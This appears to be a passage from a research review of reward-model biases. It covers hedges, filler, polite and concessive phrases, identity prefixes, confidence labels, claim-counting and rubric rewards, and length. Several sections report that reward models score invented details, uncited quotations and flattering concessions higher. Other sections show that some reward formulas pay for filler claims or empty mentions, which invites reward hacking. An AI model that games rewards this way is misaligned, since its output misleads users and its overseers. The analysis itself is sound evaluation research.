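| Hedged | I think it's | −1.86 | about 10% |

Hedged openings scored 5.89 points below plain ones, which agrees with the later finding about hedges. Confident openings also scored 3.21 points below plain ones, which is more surprising. A dislike of doubt can't explain this gap, because confident openings express no doubt, and people trusted plain and confident openings about equally.

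This reward model may lower its score for any extra words before the answer, although it scored longer mathematics solutions higher than shorter ones in Fein and colleagues' test, described in a later section. The score may instead fall because "I'm 100% certain" sounds odd in reply to a simple question, or reminds the reader that the speaker could be wrong. The averages combine many phrases, so they don't isolate the effect of any one change in wording.

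The paper also leaves some doubt about what the model scored, because it describes the response as the opening itself, such as "I think it's". If no city followed, the scores are for unfinished sentences and may not apply to complete answers. Even with a city added, the test wouldn't compare "It's Nouakchott" with "Nouakchott" alone, because the paper counts both as plain statements, the group with the highest average score.

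### Thanks and concessions in an older model

Some opening words raised the score of a correct answer in Logan Riggs's *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The model was built on GPT-J, a language model from 2021, and is now mainly of historical interest.

Riggs added "Thank you. No problem!" to the answer "France's capital is Paris." and the score rose considerably. Adding only "Thank you" raised it less. He found the same pattern with "The capital of France is Paris." The added words don't help answer the question, and "Thank you" is normally the user's line. They are closer to filler than a hedge is, although they add a social gesture. Riggs tried them both before and after the answer, so the result isn't only about prefixes.

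To find which parts of the model's internal state were responsible, Riggs used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable pattern in the text. He used a list of about 32,000 features for each of six layers of the reward model. He estimated every feature's effect on the score, selected the 300 that seemed most important, then removed these one at a time and recalculated the score. If the score fell when a feature was removed, that feature had been raising it.

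Four features were active on the polite phrase. One responded to "Thank you!", two to parts of "No problem" when "Thank you" came before it, and one to the punctuation after "thank you". When Riggs removed all four, the scores fell, but the scores of unrelated control responses did not change. The score fell to that of the answer without the added words in only two versions, both based on "The capital of France is Paris." In one version of "France's capital is Paris.", it fell a long way but stayed above the score of the answer without the added words.

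The removal test is therefore good evidence that the model rewarded the polite phrase, but the four features account for only part of the gain. The rest could come from features that Riggs didn't remove, or from other changes the phrase introduced. In a different set of examples, he noticed that this model gave higher scores to responses with punctuation, and "Thank you. No problem!" adds two punctuation marks.

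The score of a correct answer rose even more when the response also conceded that the user was right and the assistant was wrong. Riggs found this large gain for the question about Paris and for three others, about the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Removing three features, one for "I stand corrected" and two for "You're right", lowered the score but again left part of the gain. Unlike filler, a concession makes a claim about who is right, and rewarding it regardless of the facts means rewarding flattery.

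Extra words didn't always raise the score in this model. Responses that repeated earlier text scored lower, and removing a feature for repetition had a large effect on exact repeats but a small effect on paraphrases. The model was also weak by later standards. When a reader of the study asked why the model's preferences were so superficial, Riggs guessed that it was too simple, and said he would be very surprised to find the same faults in a reward model for ChatGPT.

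### The same kind of prefix can help or hurt

Whether an opening raises or lowers the score can depend on the training data. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, placed short statements such as "I am a woman." before responses that were otherwise identical. (The abstract mentions "query prefixes", but in the experiments the statements come before the response, not the user's question.)

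The reward models were trained on two kinds of preference data. The first was Reddit comments, where the comment with more votes counts as the better one. The second was an Anthropic dataset of responses written by language models.

For one model trained on Reddit's legal-advice forum, adding "I am a woman." before a response raised its score in 98.8% of cases, and adding "I am a man." raised it in 93.0%. The model normally gave the better of two responses the higher score 79% of the time, but that fell to 61% when "I am a woman." came before the worse one.

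For these two statements, the models trained on Anthropic's data instead preferred the response with no added words. Results for statements about race were less consistent, and "I am white." did about as well as no statement. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a personal statement looks unnatural before machine-written text.

Unlike the models that scored "Rome", these models read both responses together in a single text, so their scores compare the two instead of rating each separately. The responses were also mostly advice, not one-word facts, and a statement of identity is new information, even if it has no bearing on the legal question. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that reward models in general prefer responses without an introduction.

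### Tests of "Sure!" and restated questions

A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test that isolates filler before a short factual answer. Several studies come close, but each combines the opening with something else.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives "Sure!" as an example under a bias towards exclamation marks, which it measures by counting exclamation marks anywhere in the response. "Sure! It is Rome." and "It is Rome!" both have one, so the count can't distinguish an opening word from an exclamation mark at the end of the answer.

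The same paper has a measure that divides the number of tokens a response shares with the question by the number of tokens in the response. Restating the question would raise this value. Counting words instead of tokens and ignoring capitals, "The capital of Italy is Rome" gets 0.83 because five of its six words appear in "What is the capital of Italy?" "It is Rome" gets 0.33 and "Rome" gets 0. But a long response that uses the question's words throughout could also get a high value, so this measure doesn't isolate the opening either.

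*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a language model to check responses for unwanted features. Its instructions use one label, "unnecessary verbosity", for restated questions, filler, repetition and uninformative elaboration. A response with any of these can get the label, but only if it is substantially longer than the request warrants. It isn't clear that the two extra words in "It is Rome" would count.

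An earlier study, *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), analysed preference data and found that both people and GPT-4 favoured an affirmative tone and exclamation marks. That gives some reason to expect "Sure!" could raise a score. But the responses in such data differ in many ways at once, and a friendlier one may also be more helpful.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test of small changes in wording, *reWordBench*. They applied 28 kinds of change to the questions and responses in an existing benchmark and checked whether reward models still preferred the better response. One change adds a meaningless phrase, such as "and true is true", repeated five times. This filler is added to the end of the text in both responses, so it doesn't test whether words placed before a correct answer lower its score.

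Adding filler to both responses is a sensible way to test whether a ranking is stable. Wu and colleagues point out that a change in style can justify a lower score, and that applying it to both responses should leave their order the same. For the same reason, the ranking can't show whether filler lowers scores in general. If the added phrase lowers each score by 1 point, scores of 4 and 2 become 3 and 1, and the better response still scores 2 points higher. Measuring the penalty requires adding the phrase to only one response.

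The paraphrases in Wu and colleagues' benchmark also don't test introductory phrases, the most common kind of opening. They used a language model to reword the responses and had to tell it not to begin with anything like "Here is the paraphrased text:" to keep the meaning and format the same.

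## Does it matter whether the words added after the answer are true?

The truth of the added words can affect the score, but false additions don't reliably lower it. One leading reward model gave higher scores on average to responses with invented details. Some other rewards count supported claims, so they distinguish true additions from false ones, but irrelevant true statements also raise the score.

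Unlike an opening such as "It is", a suffix can add one or more new facts. Four kinds of suffix need separate tests.

| Kind of suffix | Example |
|---|---|
| True and relevant | Rome, the capital since 1871 |
| True but irrelevant | Rome. Venice has many canals. |
| False | Rome, the capital since 1971 |
| Statement of confidence | Rome. Confidence: high |

The responses with the two dates form a minimal pair because they differ in a single digit. Some suffixes, such as "Hope this helps!", make no checkable claim. In Nikulkov's demonstration, one true suffix and two that he labelled wrong all ranked below "Rome", but he doesn't report by how much. Most of the evidence on suffixes comes from longer responses to other kinds of question.

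### An automated search for unwanted preferences

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for features that raise a reward model's score but make a response worse. They studied Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models in the tests of hedges. Their search doesn't start from a list of suspected biases. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes user prompts on one topic, six other language models supply answers, and the reward model scores them.
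2. Another language model compares the answers to a prompt and lists features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention reward model biases, because it might then simply name the well-known ones.
3. For each feature, a language model rewrites answers to include it and changes as little else as possible. The strength of the feature is the average score with it minus the average score without it.
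4. A judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the better version of each pair. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average score but the judge prefers it less than half the time.
5. The search keeps the features that best combine a high score with a low opinion from the judge, asks a language model for variations on them, and tests those in turn.

The variations can end up very different from the first idea. In one run, the search began with typing errors, which lowered the score by 0.40. It then tried repeated words, which lowered the score by 0.76, and extra spaces between words, which raised it by 0.91. In the final test, triple spaces raised the score by at least 1 point on average, although the judge almost never preferred them.

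For that final test, Wang and colleagues used new prompts and three rewriting models from different companies, so that one model's rewriting style couldn't explain a result. They tested 17 features from 7 of their 20 topics. Ten significantly raised the reward model's score and significantly lowered the judge's rating. The table gives the results for six additions, including one that the researchers themselves described. Ranges cover the three rewriters.

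| Addition | Topic of the prompts | Average change in score | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific false details | made-up events | +2.52 | 16% |
| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| Claim to learn continuously | the assistant's own nature | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17% to 26% |
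| Short explanations in brackets | the assistant's own nature | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26% to 39% |
| "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.88 to +0.96 | 50% |

The first row came from a follow-up to the second. After the search found the preference for quotations, Wang and colleagues suspected a wider preference for invented content, so they asked the rewriters to add specific details that were false but "not overtly wrong". By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a 93% chance that a labeller would choose the version with the false details, but the judge chose it only 16% of the time.

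The effects behind these averages varied a lot from pair to pair. The test used about 250 pairs for each rewriter and feature, so the margin of error for one rewriter's quotations (1.29 ± 0.44) implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of that rewriter's quotations lowered the score. "Hope this helps!" had a smaller but more consistent effect, and the same calculation suggests it lowered the score in only about one pair in eight.

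In these results, the closest thing to filler after an answer is "Hope this helps!", which raised the score even though the reward model usually penalized exclamation marks, by 1.02 points on a broad mixture of prompts. The judge showed no preference for or against the phrase, so the effect didn't count as a bias under the search's definition. The phrase also came after programming answers with sample code, where it makes up a much smaller part of the response than it would after a short answer like "Rome".

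### Why the result differs from the answers about Rome

Invented details raised the Skywork model's average score, whereas both suffixes that Nikulkov labelled wrong made the answer score lower than "Rome" alone. One likely reason is that the invented details were harder to recognise as false. "The City of Love" is an unfamiliar nickname for Rome, but the details in the automated search concerned events that a language model had invented, and the rewriters had instructions to avoid obvious errors. A reward model that sees only the text can't look up whether an agency made a particular statement, but good answers often include a named source and a quotation.

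The original responses also differed. "Rome" is already a complete and correct answer, so a suffix can easily make it worse. In the printed examples of the quotation feature, the original responses don't answer the question. One user asked whether an update to the video game *Elden Ring* had secretly enabled play between consoles and PCs. The original response was a single sentence saying the assistant couldn't verify this. The rewritten version added a statement from the game's developer, "No crossplay changes." That addition made an unhelpful reply look like an answer, and a reward model could favour it for that reason without favouring falsehood itself.

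Wang and colleagues partly controlled for this in the test of false details. The rewriters had to keep refusals as refusals and answers as answers. They also had to keep the length roughly the same, which makes extra words a less likely cause of the 2.52-point gain. The length control was loose in practice, at least for the quotations. In another printed example, the invented quotation adds 8 words to a 12-word response. Adding "also known as The City of Love" to "Rome" is a much larger proportional change, from one word to eight. A reward model that penalizes unnecessary length might therefore score the longer answer lower whether or not the added words were true.

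The topic probably matters too. Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics and found that the average change ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. It was −2.34 for short explanations of scientific concepts, the topic closest to factual questions. The effect of spacing can reverse between topics, so a preference for false details found with made-up events may not extend to questions about capital cities. The two experiments also used different reward models, which could explain the difference.

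A small test could separate the effect of an error's obviousness from the effect of its length. A researcher would score "Rome, the capital since 1871" and the same answer with 1875 or 1971 as the date. All three have the same number of words, and only the first is true. If 1971 scored far below the others while 1875 scored about the same as 1871, the reward model would be penalizing obvious errors but not plausible ones. If all three scored about the same, and well below "Rome" alone, the penalty would depend little on whether the added words were true. Adding the same dates to a response of several sentences would show whether a false remark lowers the score less in a longer text.

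### Do preferred confidence labels match correctness?

A label such as "confidence: high" describes the answer, not the city. Whether the label is appropriate depends on how likely the answer is to be right. Fein and colleagues tested such labels on the same five reward models and four question collections they used for hedges.

For each question, Fein and colleagues first checked whether the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score among the options. They then added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" and "confidence: high" to the correct answer and recorded which version scored highest. They used words instead of the 0 to 10 scale from an earlier test by other researchers because some reward models gave higher scores to particular numbers regardless of the answer.

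They measured the Spearman correlation between the preferred label and the reward model's success on the question, which is how closely the two agree when their values are ranked. It is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. A calibrated reward model would prefer "high" on questions where it can identify the right answer and "low" on the others, which would give a correlation near 1.

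| Reward model | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 |

Even the best result is far from calibration. Suppose a reward model identifies the right answer to half the questions and always prefers either "high" or "low". A correlation of 0.35 could then mean that it prefers "high" on 67.5% of the questions it gets right and 32.5% of those it gets wrong. Someone who used the preferred label to predict whether the model was right would be wrong about a third of the time, and for DeBERTa the label would not help at all.

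Skywork-Llama-8B did best here despite its large hedging penalty. The two results are compatible because the correlation depends on whether the preference for confidence varies with question difficulty. A reward model can penalize hedging in general and still penalize it less on questions where it would have chosen the wrong answer.

Under the paper's definition, an ideal reward model prefers high confidence if and only if the answer is correct. This doesn't quite fit the procedure, which attaches labels only to correct answers. An ideal model would prefer "high" every time, and a label that never changes can't correlate with anything. The numbers make more sense as a measure of whether the preferred label reflects the reward model's own ability to answer the question. They don't show how the model treats "confidence: high" after a wrong answer, which would be the more dangerous combination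 for a reader.

The test also has no version without a label. A reward model might score all three labelled answers far below the plain one, and the correlation would be the same. If every example counts equally, the result also depends very little on simple factual questions, because PlausibleQA supplies only 2.7% of the total. (Fein and colleagues also tried to improve the correlations, which a later section covers.)

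Developers can instead decide in advance how much to reward a model for admitting doubt. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods for training language models to be more accurate. One method, KnowRL, gives a correct answer 2 points, a wrong answer −1 and an explicit refusal to answer 1 point. If the model is right with probability p, it can expect 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points from answering, so refusing is better whenever p is below two thirds. This part of the reward gives a cautious correct answer the same 2 points as a confident one.

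### True additions and rewards that count claims

The automated search also gives some evidence about true additions in an ordinary scalar model. The short explanations in brackets, such as "amplitude over time" after "waveforms", were mostly accurate and related to the question. They raised the score by about 1.5 to 2.2 points, although the judge usually found them unnecessary. The advice about distress had an even larger effect. One user claimed that a "shadow government" had stolen an election, and the original response correctly dismissed the claim. The addition suggested seeing a mental health professional if the topic was upsetting. This shows that an unrequested addition can raise a scalar score, although the advice isn't a factual claim like the remark about Venice.

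Unlike a scalar model's single score, some newer rewards treat truth and relevance separately. They split a response into claims and check each against evidence. FactGRPO, another of the methods that Amatya and colleagues compared, uses this formula:

reward = S / (1 + T) + a × log(1 + S) + b × relevance

T is the number of claims in the response, and S is the number that the evidence supports. The relevance term is a rating from a language model judge, and the developers choose the weights a and b. In the released configuration, a is 0, so the second term disappears. The first term already distinguishes the examples at the start of this section if "Rome" counts as one claim and each suffix as another.

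| Response | Supported claims | All claims | S / (1 + T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Rome, the capital since 1871 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Rome. Venice has many canals. | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Rome, the capital since 1971 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

Truth matters here, since changing one digit in the date halves the score. Adding the remark about Venice raises the score as much as adding the correct date, so relevance has no effect. The direct answer scores lower than an answer with either true addition, the opposite of the order Nikulkov found. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when a response contains no claims, but it also means that each additional supported claim raises the score.

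The formula can even reward guessing. Adding a claim that has probability p of being supported changes the expected first term from S / (1 + T) to (S + p) / (2 + T), which is an increase whenever p is greater than S / (1 + T). A response with 10 supported claims out of 25, close to the average for FactGRPO's biographies, has a first term of 10 / 26, or 0.38. Another claim with just a 40% chance of being supported would raise that term on average. An irrelevant claim that is certain to be supported would raise it more, because it offsets some of the unsupported claims.

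The relevance term is meant to prevent this, but Amatya and colleagues found that it contributes little compared with the first term. In biographies written by the trained model, the reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims. The researchers call these "filler claims", although they add facts, unlike "It is" or "Hope this helps!". Filler claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies.

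This is good evidence of an incentive, but weaker evidence that training made the policy act on it. The share of biographies with irrelevant claims ranged from 36% to 46% among the models that gave long answers, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. It also made slightly fewer claims per biography than the untrained model (25.4 against 27.6). Amatya and colleagues used only a tenth of the original amount of training, and a longer run might have produced a different result.

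The count of irrelevant claims is probably too high as well, because the language model that labelled the claims often marked relevant ones as irrelevant. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, 99% of the claims the model had kept as relevant were relevant, but only 55% of those it had removed were irrelevant. Even people find it hard to judge whether a fact belongs in a biography, and the judgment would be easier for a question that asks for one fact.

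FAITH, a third method in the comparison, has a reward that favours short answers. It was designed around questions with a known reference answer, and it accepts a response if the response appears within that answer. If the reference is "Rome", the reward accepts "Rome" but rejects both the true "Rome, the capital since 1871" and the false "Rome, the capital since 1971". Neither longer response appears within "Rome", so the truth of the added words makes no difference.

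FAITH's earlier training stage also uses short reference answers as its targets. Together, the two stages push the model towards one-word answers, even on tasks that need longer ones. When Amatya and colleagues asked for biographies, the FAITH model's responses contained an average of 0.6 claims. Although both methods aim to improve accuracy, FactGRPO rewards true statements added after the answer, while FAITH rejects them.

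### Rewards that add up criteria

Rubric rewards have a similar problem with a different cause. The reward is usually the total weight of the criteria a response meets divided by the total weight available. (Criteria with negative weights can subtract points for unwanted behaviour.) Suppose a poorly designed rubric for the question about Italy has three criteria of equal weight: the response names the right capital, adds a true fact about the city it names, and ends politely.

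| Response | Criteria met | Reward from adding | Reward if all must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 1 of 3 | 33 | 0 |
| Milan, the largest city in Lombardy. Hope this helps! | 2 of 3 | 67 | 0 |
| Rome, the capital since 1871. Hope this helps! | 3 of 3 | 100 | 100 |

When the points are added, a wrong answer with two easy extras earns twice the reward of the direct correct answer. Unless a criterion asks for the main point early, the main point and the extra material each earn the same reward wherever they appear. In a medical example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of this kind of reward, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters.

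That study measured the incentive before any training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 prompts in each of four fields and recorded how much the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding correct and relevant material that no criterion had asked for raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in creative and other writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. Rewording the medical answers without changing their meaning moved the reward by only about 1 point.

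A judge that applied the criteria strictly would give no credit for material outside them. The gains suggest that the judge often treated the additions as meeting one of the listed criteria, or as meeting it better than the original text did. The additions also lowered a separate score that penalizes redundancy by 25 to 38 points. They were true and relevant, so the result doesn't show how an unrelated remark, like the one about Venice, would affect the reward.

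Other edits to the medical answers came closer to empty or harmful additions. This table shows how they affected scores under three methods. The first simply adds up the points for each criterion. The other two group the criteria and give credit only when every criterion in a group is met. The last column shows ProRubric, the paper's proposed method, which also rewrites each group as a single description with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit.

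| Edit to the answer | Adding points | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

When scores were simply added, mentioning an item raised the reward by several points, even without any useful discussion of it. Including a needless and risky test did not lower the reward, because no criterion ruled it out. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by less than 1 point, so replacing that advice with an empty mention could raise the reward overall. In science, where the criteria required actual derivations, merely naming an item usually left the reward unchanged.

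Grouping removed most of the credit for empty mentions, and the failure clauses penalized the needless test, but ProRubric still rewarded unrequested substance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that, in medicine, naming an item earned 6% as much as adding unrequested material under ProRubric. Since naming earned 2.2 points, the unrequested material must have earned between 33 and 41, compared with 22.7 under ordinary addition. The paper acknowledges that longer answers can still gain credit from multiple groups.

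Grouping also doesn't fix criteria that reward the wrong things. In the invented rubric, requiring all three criteria gives the answer "Milan" a 0, but it also gives "Rome" a 0. To reward the direct answer, the developer would have to remove the criteria for an extra fact and a polite ending, or add one that penalises unrequested material.

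## Do shorter correct answers score higher in general, and how is that measured?

Shorter correct answers do not consistently score higher. Reward models from around 2023 usually scored longer responses higher, while several recent ones score a correct mathematics solution lower after a verbose rewrite. The result also depends on how the effect of length is measured, because longer responses tend to contain more information and answer bigger questions. One of the reward models from the hedging tests appears to score long responses higher by one measure and short ones higher by another.

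### The early preference for long responses

Length bias first attracted attention as a preference for long responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured it in reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. Those models are now mainly of historical interest, but the results help explain why later developers tried to remove the preference.

The researchers took eight responses to each question and calculated the correlation between length and score, which is positive when longer responses tend to score higher. The average correlation was high for all three kinds of training data, although the longer response was preferred in only 56% to 63% of the labelled pairs.

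| Training data | Source of labels | Correlation of length and score | Rise in score after training a policy | Rise at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, long answers to open questions | people | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Stack, answers to technical questions | votes | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| RLCD, conversations | generated automatically | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

The last two columns come from policies that Singhal and colleagues trained with these reward models. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens during training, and the average score rose by 0.82 points. To measure how much of this rise came from length, they grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and compared scores before and after training within each range. The average rise within a range was only 0.02 points, so about 98% of the gain came from writing longer responses.

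That figure is uncertain because few WebGPT responses had the same length before and after training. In a second run, with a stronger penalty keeping the policy closer to its starting point, the share of the gain that length couldn't explain rose from 2% to 15%, which is still small. On Stack, length explained less than half of the gain, probably because the untrained policy's responses were already close to the length limit.

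Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The formula gives a score of 1 to a response of exactly the target length and 0.5 to one of half that length. On WebGPT, with a target of 156 tokens, an automated judge preferred the policy trained with the formula to the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward model. On the other two kinds of data, the formula did one percentage point better.

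Any bias the judge had towards long responses can't fully explain the result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight WebGPT responses from the untrained policy, the judge preferred it only 48% of the time, even though these responses were longer than those from the policy trained with the formula. They suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained policy from adding repetition, so it learned to write more descriptive responses instead.

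The responses in the training data averaged between 45 and 236 tokens. A strong correlation in that range is poor evidence about how reward models score a one-word answer such as "Rome" compared with a sentence.

### Verbose solutions to mathematics problems

Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems from GSM8K to test the same five reward models that they had tested on hedges. Mathematics suits a test of length because a solution can be lengthened without changing its answer. A language model with 8 billion parameters attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers chose one correct and one incorrect attempt. They had the same language model rewrite the correct solution to be two to three times longer, with more explanation and context but the same answer.

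The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored each correct version higher than the incorrect solution.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
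| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, picked the concise correct solution no more often than chance but usually picked the verbose one. Its scores therefore depended mostly on length, or on something that came with it. It might have scored a verbose wrong solution just as highly, but the test doesn't include one.

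The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the longer version scored below the wrong answer on at least a quarter of the problems where the concise version had scored above it. Fein and colleagues attribute these drops to overcorrection, since the developers of the newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for long responses.

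This test allows a reward model to score the verbose solution lower, which many readers would agree with if the extra 306 words add nothing they need. It only requires that a wrong solution not outscore the correct one more often because the correct one is wordy. As with the hedging penalty, the change in accuracy therefore doesn't reflect any drop in score too small to put the correct solution below the wrong one.

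A "concise" response here is still a complete worked solution of 171 words. No response gives only the final number, so the test can't show whether "18" alone would score above or below the reasoning that leads to it. Expanding "Rome" to "It is Rome" also triples the length, but it adds two words rather than about 300, and no explanation.

### Three measures that can give different results

Researchers have used at least three measures of how a reward model responds to length:

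- The pooled correlation puts the responses to all prompts in one list and compares their lengths with their scores.
- The within-prompt correlation compares lengths and scores separately for each prompt, then averages the results. The correlations from 2023 are of this kind.
- The minimal-pair effect is the average change in score when a researcher lengthens a response and keeps everything else as similar as possible. The verbose rewrites are an attempt at this.

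Fein and colleagues report figures of all three kinds. They calculated the pooled correlation from responses in RewardBench 2. For the within-prompt correlations, they used a small language model to write 64 responses to each of 512 general instructions from the AlpacaEval collection, and 64 solutions to each of 807 GSM8K problems. The figures are for the reward models before any correction for length.

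| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K | Change in accuracy from verbose rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 | −7.5 |

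Only DeBERTa clearly favours length on every measure. Verbose rewrites made correct solutions lose more often under Skywork-Llama-8B, even though its pooled correlation of 0.267 suggests a moderate preference for long responses. AllenAI-Llama-8B has a higher pooled correlation and the largest drop in accuracy.

An invented example shows how one reward model can produce such a pattern. Suppose the model gives 2 points for each useful fact and subtracts 0.02 points for each word. It scores three responses to each of two questions.

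| Question | Words | Useful facts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Italy? | 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| What is the capital of Italy? | 20 | 1 | 1.6 |
| What is the capital of Italy? | 30 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Why do volcanoes erupt? | 100 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Why do volcanoes erupt? | 150 | 5 | 7.0 |
| Why do volcanoes erupt? | 200 | 6 | 8.0 |

The pooled correlation between length and score is 0.97, because responses to the volcano question are both longer and higher-scoring. The within-prompt correlation is −1 for the capital question, where extra words add no facts. It is +1 for the volcano question, where every 50 extra words lower the score by 1 point but add a fact that raises it by 2. The average of the two is 0. Adding 50 words of filler to any of the six responses lowers its score by 1 point, so the minimal-pair effect is always negative.

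Only the minimal pairs show the penalty that produced this reward model's scores. The pooled correlation alone would make it look as if the model strongly favours long responses, and the within-prompt average would make it look as if the model has no preference.

Pooled correlations can also mislead because training on pairs from the same prompt lets all of a prompt's scores shift up or down together, as an earlier section explained. If the scores for essay questions happen to be higher overall than those for factual questions, the pooled correlation will be positive even when all responses to the same question get the same score.

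The within-prompt correlations on GSM8K are close to 0 for all four newer models, although verbose rewriting lowered their accuracy by between 7.5 and 25 percentage points. This may be because 64 attempts by the same language model don't differ much in length. Suppose that each extra word lowers the score by 0.002 points, that lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words, and that scores vary by about 2 points for other reasons. Differences in length then typically change the score by only 0.1 points, and the correlation is about −0.05. At the same rate, adding 306 words would lower the score by 0.6 points, enough to reverse many close comparisons.

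Another possible reason is that long and short attempts differ in quality. A longer attempt may include a step that a shorter one skipped, or it may have gone wrong and started again. These differences can hide a penalty for length or look like one.

The right measure depends on the use. Best-of-N selection chooses among responses to the same prompt, so Fein and colleagues argue that the within-prompt correlation is more relevant to it than the pooled one. The minimal-pair effect comes closest to showing whether "It is Rome" scores lower than "Rome" because of the extra words, but it is also the hardest to measure, since changing only the length of a text is nearly impossible.

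### Controlling for what changes along with length

When the responses already exist, regression can separate the effect of length from the effects of other differences. It finds the weights that best predict a score from several properties. In the invented example, a regression on length alone gives about +0.04 points per word. Adding the number of useful facts as a second property recovers the actual rule of 2 points per fact and −0.02 per word.

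The correction works there because the number of facts is known. In real data, someone has to decide which facts are useful. If longer responses have more of some valuable property that nobody records, its effect will still count as an effect of length.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, used regression on pairs of responses. Their subject was social bias and ethical judgement, but the method would also suit factual answers. With P as the probability that one response beats the other, the formula is

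log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in length, in tokens).

When the two lengths are equal, the second term is 0, so β₀ alone determines the predicted result. The other weight, β₁, determines how much each extra token changes the odds.

In one test, Ghazaryan and Dönmez had a reward model choose between a sentence that fitted the context but expressed a stereotype and an unrelated sentence. The unrelated sentences were shorter, averaging 6.6 words against 8.4, so a preference for the stereotyped sentences might have been a preference for length. An older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model chose the unrelated sentence about 13% of the time, and the estimated share at equal lengths was also about 13%. When they replaced each unrelated sentence with one almost exactly as long as the stereotyped one, the share fell slightly, to 10%, so the difference in length didn't explain the preference.

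Another test had the opposite result. Reward models had to choose the more pleasant of two descriptions of a situation, and all five models studied in detail favoured longer descriptions. Each extra token raised the log-odds of a description being chosen by 0.07 to 0.14. By this estimate, a description with five extra tokens would beat an otherwise equal one 58% to 66% of the time. Correcting for length hardly changed overall accuracy, because the more pleasant descriptions were about as long as the less pleasant ones. A reward model can therefore have a clear preference for length that doesn't show in its overall accuracy.

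Even this estimate may not isolate length, since a longer description of a pleasant afternoon can contain more pleasant details.

The method also fails when every pair has the same difference in length. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had this problem with sentences that differed only in a pronoun, because swapping the pronoun always changed the length by the same amount. "It is" would cause the same problem because it always adds the same two words, so a regression can't separate the effect of those words from the effect of adding any two words. Researchers would need several kinds of filler with different lengths.

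When two scores are very close, their order may be noise. Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored identical inputs again in batches of a different size, and between 2% and 20% of the choices in the pronoun test changed. The calculations should have been equivalent, but small numerical differences were enough to reverse close results. Some reward models could also score "Rome" and "It is Rome" this closely, so a study of such pairs should report the size of each gap and repeat the scoring.

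### Separating information from desirability

The amount of information is especially difficult to hold constant. Hu and colleagues (2025), cited by Fein and colleagues, explain length bias by splitting a response's appeal into desirability and information. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, which a response can have at any length. Information usually increases with length, unless the extra words are filler.

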